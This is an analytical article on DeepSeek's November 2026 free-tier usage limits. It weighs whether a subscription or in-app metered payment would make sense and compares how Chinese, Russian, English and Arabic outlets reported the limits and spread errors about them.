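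These fees could also explain the 5 to 10 yuan a day that the video game enthusiast on ZOL estimated. A hundred questions a day, each with five searches and five pages fetched, would cost 5 yuan before token charges.

### Was DeepSeek preparing a subscription?

Many users wanted a membership inside the app instead. The website code that IT Home described on 14 November, the day before the limits, tracked quotas and also seemed to refer to a package called "Coding Plan", a possible sign of such a membership. Some people guessed that DeepSeek would launch the plan together with a new model, V4.1 Pro.

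IT Home added that DeepSeek had announced no price, tiers or date, and that all of this was speculation by users. The evidence for a paid plan weakened a day later, when free users began to hit a quota. Limits on free use also require code for tracking quotas, so they explain most of what the developers found. Only the name "Coding Plan" still suggests a paid product.

That name also suggests a product for programmers. In China, a coding plan is usually a subscription for people who write software with AI agents. *2026国内AI编程订阅横评* (2026), a column by the Sina user 天天时讯广角, describes one for the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM models. Zhipu releases a limited number of subscriptions at 10 a.m. each day, and use between 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. counts triple against the allowance. A similar plan from DeepSeek might suit Harness users but not help someone whose role-play had been cut off.

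DeepSeek also merged the teams for Harness, the website, the app and the developer platform into one product department on 16 October, under Cui Tianyi, the head of Harness, according to *DeepSeek产品部！1.3亿人免费用的AI变现模式参考* (2026), from the finance column 财能圈. The merger makes it easier to sell something to chatbot users, but it would make equal sense if DeepSeek only wanted a better app.

The new function for checking charges, reported on 27 November, was in the chatbot itself. After each exchange, users of the website and the updated Android app could see what it would have cost on the API, split into cache hits, cache misses and output. The chat was still free. Tide News, the Zhejiang outlet whose reporter tested the function, interpreted the function as a way to get people used to the idea of paying. TMTPost's *DeepSeek给智能装上了电表* (2026) reports another test, in which a "hello" would have cost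 0.000528 yuan, or about 1,900 greetings per yuan.

Tide News called the prices on the screen off-peak, but 0.04, 2 and 8 yuan per million tokens are the peak rates. Its screenshot appears to be from 9:51 on a Friday morning, during peak hours, so the screen may show whichever rate applies at the time.

The cost display is better evidence than the quota code that DeepSeek will start charging, because DeepSeek can limit free users without showing them a price. But the display may only be meant to encourage users to start new chats sooner, since the same screen shows how much of the context window a conversation has filled.

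DeepSeek is not known to have launched a subscription by 5 December. Releasebot's *Deepseek Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, lists nothing after 13 November. This is weak evidence on its own, since the collection also omits the cost display. But Chinese news outlets reported on a small price button within a day, so they are unlikely to have missed a subscription launch.

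### What other chatbots offer at the limit

Other companies also limited free use in late 2026, but most let users pay to continue. The terms in this table come mainly from Huxiu.

| Chatbot | Free use | What users can buy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Limited use of advanced models, deep research and file analysis | Subscriptions with higher limits |
| Claude | Free version with limits that vary by model and function | Subscriptions with higher limits |
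| Kimi | Basic access | Membership with more use of its models and more tasks at once |
| Doubao | Basic access | Professional version at 68, 200 or 500 yuan a month, since June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Daily quota, with limits on message length and idle chats | No subscription, only the separate API |

The comparison does not include the number of free messages, so it can't show whether DeepSeek's limits were stricter than the others'. ChatGPT users who run out can wait, or subscribe and continue in the same window. DeepSeek has no subscription, so its users have to wait or switch to the paid API, which means learning to use an API key.

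DeepSeek had earlier put pressure on its rivals to offer more for free. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that DeepSeek's decision to offer a leading model for free had made him reconsider what ChatGPT's free version should include.

Subscribers to other services still face limits. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in April 2026 that all the company's per-user businesses would start charging by usage as well as per user. Huxiu concluded that subscribers increasingly buy a certain number of tokens, credits or seconds of video instead of a month of access.

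### Would a flat fee lose money?

Chaping thought a membership would make DeepSeek's problems worse. Subscribers pay the same fee however much they use, so the company loses money on each very heavy user. Chaping cited Altman's remark in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, at $200 a month, because subscribers used it much more than expected. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for paying users of Claude. According to Chaping, one user on a $200 plan had used 11 billion tokens, worth about $35,000 at API prices.

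Chaping argued that if companies with much better access to Nvidia's chips couldn't offer unlimited use, DeepSeek certainly couldn't. DeepSeek would have to limit paying customers too, and people leaving one-star reviews would then accuse it of greed.

The free tier makes this problem worse. A gym can charge a low flat fee because many members rarely come. DeepSeek would have few subscribers like that, since someone whose monthly use is worth 0.63 yuan would have no reason to subscribe. Most subscribers would be people who kept hitting the quota.

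But even heavy chatbot users are not very expensive at DeepSeek's prices. The storyteller in the earlier example uses 17.7 yuan's worth a month off-peak, or 35.5 yuan's worth at peak hours, about half the price of Doubao's cheapest tier. The average Harness user, by contrast, uses about 122 yuan's worth off-peak. A flat fee could therefore work for chat and fail for agents, which is presumably where Claude's 11 billion tokens went. (With Harness's mix of tokens, that many would cost only about $112 at DeepSeek's off-peak prices.)

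A membership can also have a quota. DeepSeek could sell, say, five times the free allowance and publish the number, which would limit how much each subscriber could cost it. It would need a quota anyway, because some people would connect automated programs to a paid account, as they had done with the free website.

Chaping is probably right that some subscribers would resent any limit. But someone who knowingly buys a fixed allowance has less reason to feel cheated than someone who discovers an undisclosed limit mid-conversation.

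DeepSeek could avoid the flat fee by letting people spend API credit inside the app. The cost display already calculates the price of each exchange. Users who run out of free messages could continue at that price, in the same window and with the same history. Most of Chaping's objection would not apply, since heavy users would pay for everything they used. DeepSeek would still have to find the computing capacity to serve them.

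### Selling capacity that DeepSeek does not have

Chaping also argued that DeepSeek lacked computing power, not money. A membership would indeed bring in little compared with what investors had already provided, and the money would not get DeepSeek chips any sooner. The app had about 130 million monthly users in June, according to 财能圈. If 2 percent of them paid 20 yuan a month, DeepSeek would collect about 624 million yuan a year, or 0.6 percent of what it reportedly raised in October.

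But a price can also determine who uses the chips a company already has. Under the quota, someone who would happily pay 50 yuan to finish writing a novel is refused just like someone passing the time, but with a price, the novelist could continue. The usual objection is that willingness to pay depends on income as well as need, so a student with an urgent thesis may be able to spend less than an office worker with a hobby.

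DeepSeek would also have to take the capacity from other users. Measured at API prices, one storyteller uses as much capacity as 28 light users. Serving 100,000 more storytellers would therefore take the capacity of 2.8 million light users, about 2 percent of the app's monthly total. DeepSeek could free up that much by tightening the free quota slightly, or limit the demand by capping the number of memberships, as Zhipu does, but serving a million storytellers would be harder.

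This problem already exists with the API. If every blocked user followed the advice to export their chats and continue elsewhere, and most chose DeepSeek's API, the load would return to its servers. The API works as an alternative for blocked users partly because most of them won't bother with it. In effect, DeepSeek rations long conversations by inconvenience, which favours people who are comfortable with technical tools over people who need the conversation most. This is a good reason to sell access inside the app, even if the revenue wouldn't buy any chips.

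财能圈 gave a different reason not to copy ChatGPT's subscription. It argued that the first Chinese company to charge for basic chat would lose users to free competitors such as Doubao and Qwen. That would seriously hurt a company trying to grow, but DeepSeek had just turned users away because it lacked computing power. DeepSeek could also keep basic chat free and charge only for extra use, as Doubao does.

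### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

DeepSeek's founder has given other priorities as a simpler reason for not selling memberships. In July 2026, during the company's first outside fundraising, Liang spoke with investors for almost four hours. According to Yicai, he repeatedly said that the goal was artificial general intelligence, not short-term traffic growth or maximum revenue. He called some of today's business opportunities "sesame seeds" next to that goal and saw no need to put all the company's resources into them. He said the main constraint on his team was computing power.

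财能圈 quoted more of Liang's remarks from a transcript circulating online. In it, Liang described restraint as a strategy that improved DeepSeek's chances of reaching its goal, and said he did not intend to build the next "super app" or make money from its users. He also said that everyone could already afford DeepSeek's prices and that lowering them would not increase demand. The column dates the meeting to May. DeepSeek has not published a transcript, so the exact wording is uncertain.

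The remark about demand now looks doubtful. DeepSeek cut its API prices in September, and by mid-November weekly use of V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter was at least 3.7 times what it had been just after the model's release. The model was also better than the one it replaced, so the price cut may explain little of the increase.

DeepSeek's revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year by October, nearly all of it from developers paying for its API, according to IT Home. 财能圈 put the API's gross margin at 82.9 percent for the first seven months of 2026 but reported a net loss of 715 million yuan, or about $100 million, for the whole company. A membership earning 624 million yuan a year would have covered about half of that loss over the same seven months, before the cost of serving its members. Liang could still reasonably decide that a membership was not worth his engineers' time while investors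 were willing to cover the losses.

His remarks explain well why DeepSeek had no subscription in November, but they are less useful for predicting what it will do next. Since that meeting, the company has created a product department, begun recruiting designers and put a price on every free reply. According to the finance column, a stock market listing would also make charging users more likely, because new shareholders may be less patient than Liang.

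## How the Russian, Korean and other press reported the limits

News of the limits began with screenshots on Chinese social media on Sunday 15 November and reached Russian technology sites by Monday evening, Beijing time. Many of the articles published in between repeat one or two short Chinese reports, including their mistakes.

### From screenshots to the Chinese press

The earliest report with a known time of publication is *因算力不足，DeepSeek对App/网页版限额使用* (2026), a three-sentence piece by Huang Xinyi of the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily. A news service carried it at 11:20 a.m. on Monday 16 November. Huang described the three limits and quoted the notices, but didn't name any users or say when the limits had begun. National Business Daily passed the report on at 11:33, crediting STAR Market Daily.

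IT Home's article, *算力承压* (2026), was on the Phoenix portal by 11:44 and may have appeared earlier on IT Home's own site. Its description of the limits is very close to Huang's. Both put "because" before a quotation that contains both the reason and the rule, which is awkward in Chinese too. Both also introduce the change as a limit on "long conversations", although the quota and the input cap apply to short ones too. IT Home probably worked from Huang's report or from the same post Huang used, but it credited neither.

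IT Home added the material that foreign journalists would use most: a date for the first complaints ("yesterday"), a count of eight outages since October, and OpenRouter's token figures. It also converted the V4.1 Flash API's availability of 99.46 percent into 47.3 hours of downtime a year. An annual figure is strange for a model that was two months old, so it helps to identify articles based on IT Home's. DoNews published the figure at 11:50, in a text that matches IT Home's almost word for word without crediting it.

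Phoenix's own technology desk seems to have checked DeepSeek's status page itself. At 12:42 the desk reported seven incidents in October and more in November, so the portal carried two different counts within an hour.

Yicai published the day's fullest report by 15:41. It included the 72-hour deadline, the user who ran out of quota in under two hours, and OpenRouter's latest weekly figure. Yicai also pointed out that the rules were not the same for everyone.

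### CNews, Lifehacker and 3DNews

Three Russian technology sites covered the limits on 16 November. CNews published *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей* (2026) at 13:21, presumably Moscow time (18:21 in Beijing). According to its headline, DeepSeek lacked capacity, old dialogues were being switched off and the daily limit ran out "instantly".

CNews named IT Home as its source, but IT Home's article doesn't mention how quickly people used up the quota. Yicai's "less than two hours" is short for a heavy user, but not instant. CNews also left the word "long" out of its description of the inactivity rule, so readers could conclude that DeepSeek had blocked every chat older than a week, including short ones.

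Lifehacker followed at 13:41, also citing IT Home, under a headline about DeepSeek failing to cope with the load. It was more careful, keeping the word "long" and adding that the restrictions did not seem to have affected all users so far. But it also wrote that DeepSeek had limited the length of conversations. The rule it described depends on how long a conversation has been idle, so a user who writes every day can keep a very long one going.

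The two sites also treated the cause differently. IT Home had called growing demand "one of the sources of pressure". CNews's summary called it "the reason". Lifehacker wrote that the models' growing popularity "may be" one of the reasons, a weaker claim than IT Home's. Lifehacker's version is the best of the three, because DeepSeek had not explained what caused the shortage.

Both sites took their figure of 33.6 trillion tokens in a week, up 801 percent, from IT Home. IT Home had used the week of 19 to 25 October, though three more recent weeks were already complete. The current figure was 59.2 trillion, and the 801 percent was an artefact of a new version's release date. Russian readers got a figure that was much too low for current use and a growth rate that was much too high. Lifehacker dated the week, but CNews's summary said only "in a week", which a reader in mid-November would naturally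 take to mean the last one.

IT Home made another mistake with these numbers, and Lifehacker repeated it. Both reported that use of V4.1 Flash had more than quadrupled in under three months, from 7.22 trillion at the turn of July and August to 33.6 trillion, but the summer figure is for the older V4 Flash.

Readers could have noticed from the article alone that something was wrong. A rise of 801 percent to 33.6 trillion implies a figure of about 3.7 trillion the week before, roughly half the summer level. Either DeepSeek's traffic had halved and then grown ninefold, or the figures were for different models.

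3DNews instead used the 59.2 trillion figure, which matches Yicai's report, though 3DNews could have taken it directly from OpenRouter. That figure was the better choice for an article about a shortage in November.

All three sites made the quota sound more definite than it was. IT Home wrote of a daily "conversation quota", a term that does not specify what is counted. CNews and Lifehacker called it a limit on the number of requests, and 3DNews called it a limit on messages. DeepSeek has not disclosed what it counts. Lifehacker also added the word "daily" to its translation of the notice, as did Yicai Global.

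CNews and Lifehacker both gave the input cap as about 40,000 characters. In Russian, that means letters, spaces and punctuation, or about 22 standard typed pages, while 40,000 Chinese characters are enough for a short novel. A Russian user could not tell from these articles how much Russian text would fit.

### Had DeepSeek commented?

3DNews reported that DeepSeek had explained the change, while Lifehacker wrote under its headline that the company had not commented. Both reports were based on the same in-app notice, in which DeepSeek told affected users that it was short of computing power. The company had not published anything outside the app.

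IT Home had specified that DeepSeek had not issued a "separate" official announcement. Lifehacker kept that word in the body of its article, where it also described the notices and the reason they gave. Only the line under the headline is wrong. A reader who stopped there would think that DeepSeek had cut people off without saying anything.

DeepSeek gave users only a sentence or two in a pop-up. It seems fair to call that an explanation, as 3DNews did, but someone who reads that "the company explained" may imagine a statement with rules and dates.

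### Sputnik in Chinese

The Russian state agency Sputnik reported the limits in Chinese at 14:43 Beijing time, several hours before CNews and Lifehacker. Sputnik credited STAR Market Daily and repeated its awkward quotation. The agency's headline linked the limits to doubts about whether DeepSeek could keep its chatbot free.

Sputnik reported the 72-hour deadline about an hour before Yicai but gave no token figure. Huang's three sentences don't mention 72 hours, so Sputnik must have had another source, which it did not name. It wrote that the period for keeping idle conversations had been "tightened" to 72 hours. That word suggests DeepSeek had started with seven days and then shortened the deadline, but the other reports show only that different users saw different figures. "Keeping" is also misleading, because DeepSeek had blocked new messages without deleting the old ones.

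Sputnik also gave a broader explanation than the other early reports. It said that demand had surged, that free users faced no price to discourage them, and that export controls kept DeepSeek from getting advanced chips, while Chinese replacements would take time. Neither Lifehacker nor TechNode mentioned chips. Sputnik's explanation is sensible, but it presented it as fact and cited no source.

The free service's separate expert mode, which had a queue at busy hours, was a tool for diverting traffic. This casts doubt on Sputnik's claim that the service had no such tools and that DeepSeek could therefore control the load only with hard limits, though expert mode may not have been enough by November.

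### TechNode and Yicai Global

TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, published a short report at 14:35 Beijing time. It relied on IT Home but left out the token figures, so it avoided both of IT Home's mistakes with them. It was the most careful about who was affected ("some received a notice") and specified that the 40,000 characters were Chinese. But it repeated the count of eight outages, which was too low.

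Yicai Global, which belongs to the same company as Yicai, published an English version of Yicai's story on 17 November with several details changed. Yicai had attributed the idea that DeepSeek had to choose between training, paying developers and free users to "an industry view", which Yicai Global changed to "an industry insider told Yicai". Yicai reported that DeepSeek had not disclosed *when* it would lift the limits, while Yicai Global reported that it had not disclosed *whether* it would. Yicai Global also dropped the word "temporarily" from Yicai's description of some old conversations as "temporarily" unavailable. The last two changes would make the restrictions seem more permanent to English readers.

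The English version also leaves out that the limits did not apply to the API and that heavy users could switch to it. It correctly reports that DeepSeek had not offered a paid option for the app, but readers willing to pay would not learn that they could pay to use the API instead. It also omits Yicai's closing criticism that a product of DeepSeek's size needs more transparent rules.

### Korean and Arabic coverage

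Korean-language searches for DeepSeek (딥시크) with the words for "free", "quota" and "limit" found no Korean article about the limits. One search included the name of the outlet AI Times, but none included ZDNet Korea, Digital Today, Electronic Times or ChosunBiz, so it is unclear whether the Korean press reported the story.

The Syrian news site Kassioun published an Arabic report, *«ديب سيك» تفرض قيوداً جديدة على مستخدمي النسخة المجانية* (2026) ("DeepSeek imposes new restrictions on users of the free version"), on 26 November. It cites only "agencies and newspapers" as its sources. It has more detail and more errors than most of the earlier foreign reports.

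Kassioun attributed its whole list of limits to DeepSeek, which had published no such list. It also said the company had partly justified the limits by citing record use of V4.1 Flash. Journalists had made that connection, probably correctly, but DeepSeek had mentioned only busy servers and a lack of computing power in its notices.

Kassioun reported that typed text and files were both capped at about 10,000 tokens or 20 pages, "roughly equivalent" to 40,000 characters. This combines two separate limits. The 10,000 tokens and 20 pages match the notice Zhidx received when it uploaded a long PDF, and the 40,000 characters are the cap on typed messages. The mistake is easy to make because a common rule of thumb for English is four characters per token, which makes 10,000 tokens equal 40,000 characters. The rule is far off for Chinese text, which takes more tokens per character.

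Kassioun also reported that users who reached the quota had to wait several hours, possibly 17 or 24. No other report includes a waiting time, and Kassioun gave no source for its figures. A 17-hour wait is possible whether the quota resets at midnight or 24 hours after the first message, so it doesn't show how the quota resets.

The site also claimed that DeepSeek still gave free users more than Claude for continuous daily use, because DeepSeek restricts the size of each input while Claude restricts session length and the number of messages. But Kassioun's own list includes a daily quota at DeepSeek, and nobody outside the company can make the comparison properly without knowing the size of that quota.

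### Which details survived

The table compares the deadline for idle conversations, the date and the token figure in nine of the reports. The date is when users first complained or when the limits began, depending on the report.

| Report | Published, Beijing time | Idle deadline | Date given | Tokens per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR Market Daily | 16 November, 11:20 | 7 days | None | None |
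| IT Home | 16 November, by 11:44 | 7 days | 15 November | 33.6 trillion |
| TechNode | 16 November, 14:35 | 7 days | 15 November | None |
| Sputnik | 16 November, 14:43 | 7 days, 72 hours for some | None | None |
| Yicai | 16 November, by 15:41 | 7 days or 72 hours | 16 November | 59.2 trillion |
| CNews | 16 November, about 18:21 | 7 days | November | 33.6 trillion |
| Lifehacker | 16 November, about 18:41 | 7 days | None | 33.6 trillion |
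| Yicai Global | 17 November | 7 days, 72 hours for some | None | 59.2 trillion |
| Kassioun | 26 November | 72 hours to 7 days | Mid-November | None |

The 72-hour deadline is missing from the reports based on IT Home because IT Home never mentioned it. A Lifehacker reader with the 72-hour deadline would therefore have expected a week, and could have found the conversation blocked on the fourth day. Kassioun kept both figures and said the deadline varied by account. That is a reasonable guess, but it could also vary by conversation.

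The reported date changed more gradually. IT Home reported that users had complained "yesterday". TechNode changed this to Sunday, so its date is not independent evidence. DoNews replaced "yesterday" with "recently" when it copied the text. Southern Metropolis Daily, like Yicai, wrote that users had complained on 16 November, which was true but left out the complaints of the day before. By 17 November, DoNews had published a brief, written by an AI model, that gave the 16th as the date DeepSeek introduced the limits rather than a date when users complained. Kassioun wrote "mid-November", which is less precise but more accurate.

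The same brief stated as fact that DeepSeek wanted to reclaim the cache of idle conversations. Southern Metropolis Daily had attributed this theory to an unnamed analysis the evening before, and DeepSeek's documentation suggests that it is wrong. DoNews also wrongly said, in the one-line summary of its copied article, that DeepSeek "cleared" conversations after seven days of inactivity. The article itself doesn't claim this, and a user who believed the summary might not have looked for text that was still there.

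21st Century Business Herald misleadingly described these as DeepSeek's first limits on free users in a headline on 18 November, too late to affect the Russian sites' reports. Kassioun could have repeated the claim but did not.

In its notice about idle conversations, DeepSeek told people that they could export their history and use it in another app. Yicai reported this in Chinese on the first day, and Chaping did later, but STAR Market Daily, IT Home, TechNode, Sputnik, Lifehacker, Yicai Global and Kassioun left it out. This omission probably mattered more to affected users than any of the errors above. Someone abroad who read about the limits before running into them would have learned that an old conversation could stop working, but not that they could move it elsewhere.
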